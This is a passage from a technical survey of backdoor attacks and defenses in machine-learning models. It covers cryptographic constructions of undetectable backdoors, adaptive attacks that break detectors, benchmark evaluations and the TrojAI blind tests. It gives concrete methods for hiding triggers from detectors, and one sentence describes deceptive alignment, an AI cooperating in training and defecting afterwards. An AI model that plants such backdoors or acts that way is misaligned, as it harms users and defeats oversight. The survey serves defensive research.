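A more serious objection is that repairs can damage clean models. Abad and colleagues applied several repairs to CIFAR-100 models that had no backdoor. Average accuracy was 68.3% after NAD and 39.6% after I-BAU, compared with 82.4% under BadExpert, a defense that usually preserves accuracy. They used each method's default settings, so careful tuning might have reduced the loss. But most of the papers they surveyed don't discuss how the defense affects a clean model, so buyers have little information about this risk.

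Suppose a company uses 1,000 models, ten of them backdoored, and repair lowers each model's accuracy by 2.7 points, the average drop in NAD's own tests. Repairing them all would make 990 clean models less accurate. With a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones, the company would repair nine backdoored models and about 50 clean ones, and leave one backdoor in place. Whether that is better depends on how much harm the remaining backdoor could do. The lost accuracy probably matters more if the models sort holiday photographs, but if they control access to a building, the harm from a single successful trigger could justify repairing every model, provided the repair works.

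The company can use a clean test set to measure how much accuracy the model lost in a repair, but without the trigger, nobody can measure how much of the backdoor the repair removed. A defender who tunes the repair on clean accuracy alone will tend to choose the gentlest setting, which may also remove the least of the backdoor.

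## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Attackers have found ways around each kind of detector, and defenders have often responded with a better one. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient detector can find.

In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor and then sells customers instructions for changing a few details of their application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the bank approves the loan.

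### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest training procedure, Train, with a dishonest one, Backdoor. Train returns a classifier h. Backdoor returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key, which lets the attacker turn an input x into a nearby input x′ with the opposite label:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The two classes are −1 and 1. The change from x to x′ acts as the trigger and may differ for every input.

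A test A examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in polynomial time, the difference

| Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1] |

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n (roughly, the length of the key) grows.

A black-box test can only query the classifier, while a white-box test also sees the architecture, all the weights and the training data. White-box undetectability is therefore the stronger guarantee, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out. Goldwasser and colleagues proved three results:

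| Backdoor | Undetectable to | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Black-box tests | Any classifier, from any training procedure | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | White-box tests | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | At least one of two standard lattice problems is hard for quantum computers |
| Random ReLU network | White-box tests | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | Sparse PCA is hard |

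A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid of points, and cryptographers base encryption on them. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting slightly higher variance along an unknown direction that has only a few nonzero coordinates.

### A backdoor that checks a signature

In a digital signature scheme, the owner of a secret key can sign any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The attacker divides each input into a main part w, a single bit y and n further bits σ, and builds this classifier:

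h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

To use the backdoor, the attacker picks y, signs (w, y) and writes the signature and y into the last n + 1 bits. In a 224 × 224 color image, a 512-bit signature and y would fit into the lowest bits of 513 pixel values, so the attacker would change at most 0.3% of the values, each by one brightness step out of 255.

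The proof that black-box tests fail is short:

1. The classifiers h and h̃ give the same answer on every input without a valid signature.
2. A test that only sends queries can therefore tell them apart only by sending an input with a valid signature.
3. Anyone who finds such an input without the secret key has forged a signature.
4. If one-way functions exist, there are signature schemes that no efficient algorithm can forge, except with negligible probability.

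Reading the network's code doesn't help anyone find a triggered input, because the code contains only the public key. Collecting triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones either, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. But someone who reads the code may well see that it checks signatures, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable to people with white-box access.

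Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to protect any network from fine-tuning. The attacker combines three copies of the network by majority vote. Changing any single weight then leaves the output the same, so every gradient is zero and gradient descent does not change the weights. However, a defender would soon notice that training had no effect.

### A backdoor hidden in random weights

The random Fourier features method trains a classifier of the form

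h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The trainer draws the vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution and the shifts bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, then learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers. Adding s to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine. For instance, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1 and gᵢ·s is 3.5, the cosine changes from 0.81 to −0.81. The sum therefore changes sign, which reverses the answer unless the input was extremely close to the decision boundary.

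Someone who knows s can easily see that the vectors gᵢ lie close to a stack of parallel planes. For anyone else, distinguishing the vectors from ordinary random ones is as hard as solving the lattice problems. The attacker can run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

Anyone who sees one input with and without this backdoor's trigger can compute the trigger, s = x′ − x, and apply it to other inputs. The guarantee is asymptotic. With d input coordinates, the attacker can restrict the trigger to d^(1/c) of them for any constant c. If d is 10,000 and c is 2, the trigger changes 100 coordinates, but the hidden problem that protects it also has only about 100 dimensions. The theorem doesn't show whether 100 dimensions are enough in practice.

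Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. This problem is more damaging because, if they are right, this backdoor gives the trainer little that an ordinary evasion attack wouldn't.

### Indistinguishable from a robust model

Suppose a training algorithm only returned classifiers with no adversarial examples. An attacker could add the signature backdoor to one of them, giving every input an adversarial example, and no efficient black-box test could distinguish the backdoored classifier from the robust original. If the attacker had a white-box undetectable backdoor for that training algorithm, inspecting the weights wouldn't help either.

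A model can therefore withstand every attack testers can run and not be robust. A randomized-smoothing certificate would still hold for such a model, but only against small changes. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze a similar defense and warn that an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger, or use an error-correcting code so that the signature survives the noise.

### Extensions to deeper networks

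The white-box proofs from 2022 cover only networks with one hidden layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers any training method, as long as the trainer obfuscates the finished model. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. If this kind of obfuscation and one-way functions exist, the attacker can plant a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable. But honest trainers would have to obfuscate their models too, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider the method far from practical.

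In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) backdoor standard pretrained image classifiers, including ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. They add a weak signal along a secret sparse direction to some of the weights and hide it under random noise. If Sparse PCA is computationally hard, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from the same classifier with only noise added. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was above 93%. Across nine combinations of architecture and dataset, the detectors Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN had an average advantage of 0.12 in telling backdoored models from clean ones, where 0 is guessing.

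Ordinary suppliers don't add this noise, so the proof doesn't show that the backdoored model looks like an ordinary one. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector shouldn't reject a noisy model that works properly and has no trigger. That seems right, but a buyer who noticed the noise would still have a reason to question the supplier. The attack also lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

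Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability for deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The attacker generates the first layer so that it maps a secret vector z close to zero, so the network gives almost the same output for x and x + z. Even a defender with unlimited computing power has at most a small advantage in detecting the backdoor, because honestly drawn matrices also map some vectors close to zero, although nobody can find those vectors efficiently in an honest model.

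This backdoor makes different inputs look alike to the network, which could help an attacker create a false match but doesn't let them change a classification by altering an input slightly. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) targets modern classifiers more directly, but according to Bogdanov and colleagues, its evidence that the backdoor survives defenses is experimental.

### Does it follow that detection is hopeless?

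Goldwasser and colleagues write that under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible." To get from their theorems to the claim that detection is hopeless, one needs something like this argument:

1. For some kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.
2. The models people use are of these kinds.
3. Real attackers can plant such backdoors, and do.
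4. The defender has to find the backdoor by examining the model alone.
5. Therefore, trying to detect backdoors is hopeless.

The mathematical claim in step 1 is about as secure as the cryptography behind it. But it concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out detecting other backdoors. Neural Cleanse, for example, still detects many patch backdoors.

Whether the proofs cover the models people use depends on what the defender can see. The signature result covers every classifier that customers rent through an online interface. If the defender can download the weights, the proofs apply only to special architectures, obfuscated models or a comparison with deliberately noisy models. None of these proofs shows that an attacker can backdoor a ResNet so that someone with the weights cannot tell it from one that an honest company trained in the usual way.

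The attacker also needs more control than data poisoning gives. Someone who only contributes poisoned examples can't insert a signature checker or choose the random weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable. The adaptive attacks of Qi and colleagues evaded several filters but came with no proof that they would evade others.

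A malicious trainer has enough control to plant an undetectable backdoor, but a client can limit that control by supplying the random numbers and requiring a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them correctly. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and the method only helps a client who specifies the algorithm and rents just the computing power.

The detector tests described so far mostly used patches, blends, warps and similar triggers, not cryptographic backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues think their signature method is simple enough for attackers to use in practice. A buyer who compared a model backdoored this way with a published design might notice the extra circuitry, but someone using the model through an interface could not.

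The argument therefore implies only that a detector's negative result can't prove a model is clean if the model comes from a capable and untrusted trainer. A positive result can still be correct and useful.

### Catching the trigger at inference

A defender doesn't have to examine the model alone. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender an input as well and ask whether it is the trigger. They define a game:

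1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a known class.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the same class that disagrees with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with a probability of 50%, and has to say which.

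The theorems depend on the trigger being random. If attackers could choose it, they could make the two cases look the same, and no strategy would beat guessing. Attackers usually choose their triggers, as Gu and colleagues did with their stickers, so the theorems don't directly apply to those attacks.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win with high probability only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. To win, the defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them and checks whether the two agree on the input in question. The sample will probably miss the few altered inputs, so the new function tends to give the answer from before the alteration. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

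If ε is one in a million, samples of 200,000 inputs have at most a 20% chance of including an altered one. With a VC dimension d of 1,000, the proof then guarantees that the defender wins about 98.5% of the time. Large neural networks can have VC dimensions in the millions, so the guarantee would cover only much rarer backdoors in them.

This general strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a class of functions has an efficient defense whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits has no efficient defense, because an attacker can obfuscate the altered function.

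Small decision trees have a much faster defense when all inputs are equally likely. A tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, and a leaf at depth k receives 2⁻ᵏ of the inputs. An honest tree with 1,000 leaves therefore sends fewer than 0.1% of random inputs to depth 20 or deeper. If the trigger reaches depth a in the honest tree and depth b in the backdoored one, the two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same pair of leaves, which is at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. If ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, then a + b must be at least 40. Since a is almost certainly less than 20, b must be greater than 20, so the defender can reject any input that reaches depth 20.

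This defense uses how the model computes its answer, and Christiano and colleagues hope to find similar defenses for other models. They study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates during training and stops when it detects signs that training is over. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, but a trained network could still be hard to interpret in a looser sense. Their positive results may not carry over to deceptive alignment, because nothing makes the trigger random in that case.

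### Removal without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removing backdoors without first detecting them to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The idea comes from earlier work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program does arithmetic modulo a large number but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, including 20 + 30. To find 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, say 17, asks the program for 20 + 17 and 30 − 17, then asks it to add the two answers. Each of the three steps fails about 15% of the time, so the result is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

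For machine learning, the repaired model must be essentially the same as one drawn from a clean distribution the defender chooses, no matter which accurate model the attacker supplied. The defender can check the suspect model's average accuracy on a random sample, but also has to know how the inputs are distributed and assume that the true labels nearly follow a certain kind of function.

One method produces a whole clean model. It works on inputs made of independent, evenly distributed bits, written as −1 or 1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of bits, and the method assumes that the true labels are close to a function whose nonzero weights are all large, such as a shallow decision tree. Even a backdoored model must give substantial weight to the same products if it is accurate. The defender finds those products by querying the suspect model, then estimates their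 weights from fresh, correctly labeled data.

Another method corrects a model's outputs one at a time when the labels are nearly a linear function of the input. To label an input x*, the defender draws two random points on a line through x*, queries the suspect model at both and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to x*. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. Each point on its own is a uniformly random input, so a backdoor that affects few inputs will rarely affect the outputs. Randomized smoothing, by contrast, queries only points near x*, all of which the attacker may have corrupted.

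The number of queries doesn't grow with n, and the defender needs no labeled data. But extending the line amplifies errors. With 100 variables, the basic method guarantees an answer within 1 of the correct value only if the suspect model's outputs are within 0.0005 of the correct values on most inputs. An improved version tolerates larger errors if the noise in the true labels is harmless.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models. Neither method applies to photographs, because nobody knows their exact distribution or a simple formula for their labels. The bank's loan classifier might come closer to meeting the requirements if approval depended on a few yes-or-no facts about each applicant. But the proof for decision trees would still require those facts to be independent and evenly split, like coin flips, which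 facts about income and debt are not.

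## How backdoor defenses are evaluated

Most backdoor defenses come without a proof, so they have to be judged by experiments. A report of those experiments should state the threat model first, then give clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) for the same network. Both measures are needed because a defense can bring the ASR to zero by ruining the network, or preserve accuracy by leaving the network unchanged. The tests should also cover clean models, several kinds of trigger and the computing time, and they should include a serious attempt to beat the defense by someone who knows how it works.

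### Adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attacker as one who starts after the defense is final, may use full knowledge of it, and is limited only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defense, the attacker may attack again.

By 2020, nearly all designers of defenses against adversarial examples tested their own work with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked how good those attacks were. They chose 13 defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, and circumvented all of them without new techniques, reducing accuracy substantially below what the designers had claimed. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense, without working out how to aim it at the new one.

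One of the 13 defenses keeps only the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which activations survive, so the output changes abruptly and deliberately masks the gradient, making it useless to an attacker. Combined with adversarial training, the defense reportedly reached 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Its designers had tested it with attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network.

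Tramèr and colleagues first ran projected gradient descent for 400 steps and saw the loss fluctuate wildly. They then plotted the loss close to a few images and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, so the gradient at any one point was a poor indicator of how the loss changed nearby. Their final attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image and followed that average for 100 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives far higher accuracy, so the added defense had made the network weaker.

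Another of the 13 is a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how much the winning class's lead over the other classes shrinks. It assumes that adversarial examples lose their lead more easily. An ordinary image might have a lead of 5 that drops to 4 with noise. Projected gradient descent makes the network as confident as possible, so it might produce a lead of 20 that drops to 8. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change stops just past the boundary between classes, where a lead of 0.1 might become a deficit of 3. Flagging any image whose lead shrinks by more than 2 would catch both attacks.

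An attacker who knows how the detector works can make an attacked image's class scores look ordinary. Tramèr and colleagues searched for a change to the image that made its scores match those of a natural image from another class. The detector's published detection rate was 71.4%, but it caught only 17% of these images, and a slower version with ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When the attackers also averaged over the noise during their search, the detector caught none.

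Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defenses. A standard set of attacks is a useful first check, but passing it is weak evidence that a defense works. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a cycle of new defenses and adaptive attacks that break them.

Adaptive attacks also work against backdoor defenses, as Qi and colleagues showed when they defeated latent separability.

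### What 183 papers tested

Researchers test backdoor defenses less thoroughly than this. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences, and recorded how each paper evaluated its defense.

| Practice | Share of the papers |
|---|---|
| Release the code | About 80% |
| Test on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | Over 73% |
| Consider an adaptive attacker | About 58% |
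| Test on ImageNet-1K | About 20% |
| Report running time | About 5% |
| Report how stealthy the attacks are | 9 papers, or 5% |

(ImageNet-1K is the usual version of ImageNet, with over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.)

The study describes two of these figures inconsistently. Its introduction says that researchers almost never test against adaptive attackers, but it counted 58% of papers as considering one (roughly 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). However, the 58% includes any paper that considered such an attacker at all, and the 13 broken defenses show that this can be inadequate. The study's conclusion also adds "only" to the phrase "on MNIST or CIFAR-10". The wording without "only" is more plausible, because the study also found that most papers use three datasets.

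Defenses are mostly tested against old attacks. BadNets and Blended are the most common, and none of the five most popular attacks is newer than 2021. Most use visible triggers and wrong labels, so good results against them are weak evidence that a defense works against clean-label attacks. Fewer than half of the papers at either kind of conference report clean accuracy, and more report attack success rate (ASR).

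Testing a defense against many attacks does not guarantee variety. Abad and colleagues point out that an attack can be stealthy in one respect and obvious in another. WaNet, which warps the image slightly, is hard to see but leaves clear traces in the latent representation. Adaptive-Blend is easy to see but leaves little trace there. A defense that looks only at latent representations could therefore stop ten attacks like WaNet and still fail against one like Adaptive-Blend.

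### The same defenses on harder data

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, four architectures (three convolutional networks and a vision transformer), and five attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and the clean-label attack Narcissus. The poison rates were 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, with unpoisoned models for comparison. The paper lists 16 defenses, though its text gives the number as 15 in some places and 16 in others.

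The table shows some of the averages at a poison rate of 5%. Metasift tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data, PDB plants a defensive backdoor during training, and Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces.

| Defense | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, ASR | ImageNet-1K, clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
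| Metasift | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |
| PDB | 62.2% | 22.0% | no result | no result |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Trap and Replace | 53.3% | 17.9% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| I-BAU | 38.6% | 25.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| BadExpert | 82.2% | 87.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| Spectral Signatures | 55.0% | 79.6% | 15.5% | 97.7% |

On ImageNet-1K, Metasift was the only defense that stopped the attacks and kept the network accurate. But it was among the worst on CIFAR-100, so a defender couldn't choose it based on the ImageNet-1K result alone. The difference is odd because ImageNet-1K is the harder dataset.

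The results for Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) show why an attack success rate (ASR) can't be interpreted without the model's accuracy. A network that assigns every image to the same one of 1,000 classes has an accuracy of 0.1%. Its ASR is 100% if that class is the target and 0% otherwise. NAD's average ASR of exactly 50% would be expected if half of the repaired networks assigned every image to the target class. NAD had the same ASR on unpoisoned ImageNet-1K models.

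The default settings probably make several of the defenses look worse than they are, as Abad and colleagues acknowledge. A real defender would notice an accuracy of 0.1% and change the settings.

Two of the study's five attacks, AdvDoor and Narcissus, failed on ImageNet-1K, with an ASR below 2% even without a defense, so the results on that dataset come from only the other three. A clean-label attacker can poison only images of the target class, which make up about 0.1% of the data when there are 1,000 classes, well below the lowest poison rate in the study. On CIFAR-100, WaNet reached an ASR of only 34–48% before any defense. None of the five attacks was adapted to a particular defense, although the study recommends doing so.

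Abad and colleagues also repeated one CIFAR-100 setting ten times. Clean accuracy hardly changed between runs for most defenses, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. A paper that reports a single run could therefore make a defense look better or worse than it is by chance.

They also tried three detectors, Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN, on ten backdoored models in each setting. The detectors recognized successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors but missed successful Narcissus ones. The test as described included no clean models, so the detectors' false positive rates can't be calculated from it.

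The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time, and some methods did not finish within ten hours. Few research groups could repeat this for every new defense, so Abad and colleagues want a public list of baseline results for comparison.

### BackdoorBench

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides common code for 20 attacks and 32 defenses, a public leaderboard, and the trained models. It tests 16 of the defenses against 12 of the attacks on four datasets and four architectures, at poison rates from 0.1% to 10%, for a total of 11,492 attack-defense evaluations.

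Their overview is more favorable to the defenses than that of Abad and colleagues. With one standard architecture and a poison rate of 5%, most defenses weakened the backdoor without a large loss of clean accuracy. But three of the four datasets have small images or few classes, and most defenses did much worse on the fourth, Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Both studies therefore show that success on easy datasets doesn't carry over to harder ones. They also show that BadNets is a poor test, because most defenses remove it easily, while many still fail against the equally old Blended attack.

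Wu and colleagues also measure how often the network classifies a triggered image correctly after a defense is applied. A defense can stop the network from classifying a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit" and still leave it classifying the sign as "yield". Defenses restored the correct label least often on the datasets with the most classes.

A higher poison rate doesn't always make a backdoor harder to remove. For four defenses that fine-tune the network, the remaining attack success rate (ASR) rose with the poison rate at first and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues examined one clean-label attack to find out why. At a 5% poison rate, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning barely changed its weights. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, so fine-tuning changed the network more and weakened the backdoor. Testing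 these defenses only at a 10% poison rate would make them look more effective than they are.

BackdoorBench combines the changes in ASR and clean accuracy into a single rating:

rating = ( max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1 ) / 2

On this measure, a defense that does nothing scores 0.5. A defense that lowers the ASR from 95% to 0% but also lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 10% scores (0.95 − 0.80 + 1)/2 = 0.575, which is higher even though the network is now useless. The same defense would score 0.11 on TrojAI's Fidelity metric, which multiplies the two effects.

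### What a defense costs

The rating also depends on how accurate the network was before the defense. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) traced apparent accuracy gains from some repairs on the BackdoorBench leaderboard to a setting in the training code. Training normally ends with smaller and smaller steps, which improves the final accuracy. For three of the attacks, including WaNet, the code was set to reduce the step size after 100 passes through the data, but training stopped at 100. This left the backdoored networks undertrained, and fine-tuning them completed their training.

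To separate this effect from the accuracy lost by removing a backdoor, Xu and colleagues trained a "twin" of each network with the same settings but at most ten poisoned images, then applied the same defense to it. Three repairs appeared to raise the accuracy of WaNet's twin by an average of 1.84 points, but lowered it by 0.78 points after the researchers corrected the setting. The researchers also read 48 papers that propose defenses and cite BackdoorBench, and found two that had used such results to claim that a defense did not reduce accuracy.

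The twins can also be used to measure how a defense affects a clean model. On CIFAR-10 twins of BadNets networks, all eight defenses lowered accuracy. Seven lowered it by between 0.13 points (fine-tuning) and 5.70 points (I-BAU). Anti-Backdoor Learning lowered it by 33 points, although Li and colleagues had reported a loss of less than one point when they ran it on a clean dataset.

If a share p of the models has a backdoor, the expected cost of applying a defense to all of them is

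(1 − p) × (cost on a clean model) + p × (cost on a backdoored model)

I-BAU lowered scores by 5.70 points on clean twins and 3.85 points on backdoored networks. If 1% of a company's models have backdoors and it applies I-BAU to all of them, it should expect to lose an average of 5.68 points per model. A leaderboard that tests only backdoored networks would show a loss of 3.85 points.

The accuracy that defenses take away from clean models also varies widely between studies. In tests by Xu and colleagues, NAD reduced accuracy by 0.33 points. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) tested defenses on 48 clean models and reports that NAD and I-BAU reduced accuracy by an average of 20 to 31 points, with one model falling below 10% accuracy. That paper promotes a rival method, which repairs a model only if a detector flags it first. The detector flagged 12 of the 48 clean models, but the unnecessary repairs lowered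 accuracy by an average of only 2.7 points. The two studies used different datasets, architectures and settings, so neither NAD figure can be assumed to apply to another model.

An average over all classes can also hide serious damage to one class, which matters if that class is "stop sign". *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair called D3 that reduced the ASR of a CIFAR-100 network to 0.05% and raised its overall accuracy by 0.72 percentage points. This result is almost perfect by the usual measures, but accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 24 to 26 points. CIFAR-100 has 100 equally common classes, so a loss of 25 points in one of them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points, and small gains in other classes can more than make up for it.

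The worst class wasn't always the attacker's target, and it changed from one repair to another, so testers have to check every class. Song and colleagues propose reporting the largest loss in any class alongside overall accuracy and ASR. They also cite work by Min and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues showing that some backdoors with a low ASR after repair are only dormant, and that an attacker can revive them. Measuring ASR only once, straight after the repair, would miss this.

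### When backdoors are rare

Researchers usually test detectors on about as many backdoored models as clean ones. For example, *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) used ten of each per setting and ran every detector five times on each model. Backdoored models may be much rarer in practice, in which case a much larger share of the same detector's alarms would be false.

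Take a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones, and run it on 10,000 models.

| | 5,000 models have a backdoor | 10 models have a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged | 4,500 | 9 |
| Clean models flagged | 250 | About 500 |
| Chance that a flagged model has a backdoor | 94.7% | 1.8% |
| Chance that an unflagged model has a backdoor | 9.5% | 0.01% |

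If π is the share of backdoored models, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

πT / ( πT + (1 − π)F )

The detector's ROC-AUC is the same in both columns because it doesn't depend on the ratio of positives to negatives. A user can't tell from ROC-AUC alone whether an alarm is nearly conclusive or almost certainly false.

An alarm in the second column is still useful because it raises the chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to 1.8% and reduces the number of models that need a closer look from 10,000 to about 509. A second detector with the same error rates would flag about eight of the nine backdoored models and 25 of the clean ones, so about a quarter of the models flagged twice would have a backdoor. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but if a clean model has a natural backdoor, both may flag it for the same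 reason.

For half of the first detector's alarms to be correct when 10 in 10,000 models have backdoors, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. Small tests can't show that a detector meets this rate. A detector that raises no false alarms on ten clean models could have an actual false positive rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Running it five times on the same ten models doesn't replace testing more models. Showing that the rate is below 0.09% would take about 3,300 clean models with no false alarms.

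Those clean models also have to resemble the ones the detector will check. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a weight-based detector for fine-tuned language models that at first had no false positives, but all the clean models in that test came from the same training recipe. When the researchers trained clean models with a quarter of the usual step size, two of them scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. After the researchers rescaled the weight changes to a typical size, the detector flagged none of the six clean models in the new test. But they found the problem only because they thought to vary the step size, and designers may overlook other differences between their own models and other people's. This is one reason to have someone else build the test models and keep them hidden, as TrojAI did.

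## The TrojAI program's blind tests of detectors

IARPA's TrojAI program is the largest public test of backdoor detectors. IARPA announced it in February 2019, and Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026. Four groups of contractors built detectors, and outside teams could submit their own. NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and other institutions built the models and ran the tests.

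### Threat model and procedure

In TrojAI's threat model, an organization gets a finished model from a third party and has to decide whether to trust it. It can't see the training data or control the training. It also wants an automatic tool, not an expert who studies each model by hand. The tests worked as follows:

1. A team developed its detector on a public set of models labeled as clean or backdoored.
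2. It packed the detector into a container, a single file with all the software the program needs, and uploaded the file.
3. NIST's server looked for new files about every ten minutes and copied each container to an isolated virtual machine with one graphics processor and no network connection.
4. The detector examined each hidden model and returned a probability that it had a backdoor.
5. The server scored these probabilities and posted the result on a public leaderboard.

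If NIST had sent the test models to the teams instead, a person might have found a backdoor by studying a model's outputs, which would have been weak evidence that the detector worked.

Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, so they might have learned about the hidden models by trial and error. To check for this, NIST kept a second hidden set, called the holdout set.

### The models

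The staff trained 19,264 models for the program, about half of them with backdoors. They ranged in size from malware classifiers and game-playing agents with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

| Kind of model | Datasets | Models | Size (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (sentiment, names, questions) | 6 | 6,882 | 1,088 |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 | 1,042 |
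| Malware and other security tasks | 6 | 2,568 | 44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 | 61 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 | 208 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 | 815 |

Language models take up a quarter of the storage but make up only 1% of the models.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, so the staff planted backdoors by changing the rewards. In one task, LavaWorld, an agent must cross a grid to a green square without stepping in lava. An agent that reaches the green square at step t, out of at most T, earns 1 − 0.9t/T, so arriving at step 20 of 100 earns 0.82. When the trigger was present, the staff rewarded the agent for entering lava instead. At first, the trigger was an artificial change to the numbers representing the agent's view of the grid. In a later version, it was a cross of five lava squares, which an attacker could arrange without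 tampering with the agent's sensors.

For the PDF malware classifiers, the staff described each file by 135 numbers, such as its page count. They found the numbers that most influenced a clean classifier and set between 3 and 30 of them to chosen values. They kept only changes that corresponded to a valid PDF, since a real attacker has to send a file that opens.

### From cross-entropy to ROC-AUC

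TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, where lower is better and a detector that always gives a 50% chance of a backdoor scores 0.69. To complete an early round, a team had to score at most half of that, or 0.3465. In *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), the organizers announced that several entries had scored below this limit. The best had a cross-entropy of 0.225 on the holdout set of 100 models, with a margin of error of about 0.10, and a ROC-AUC of 0.971.

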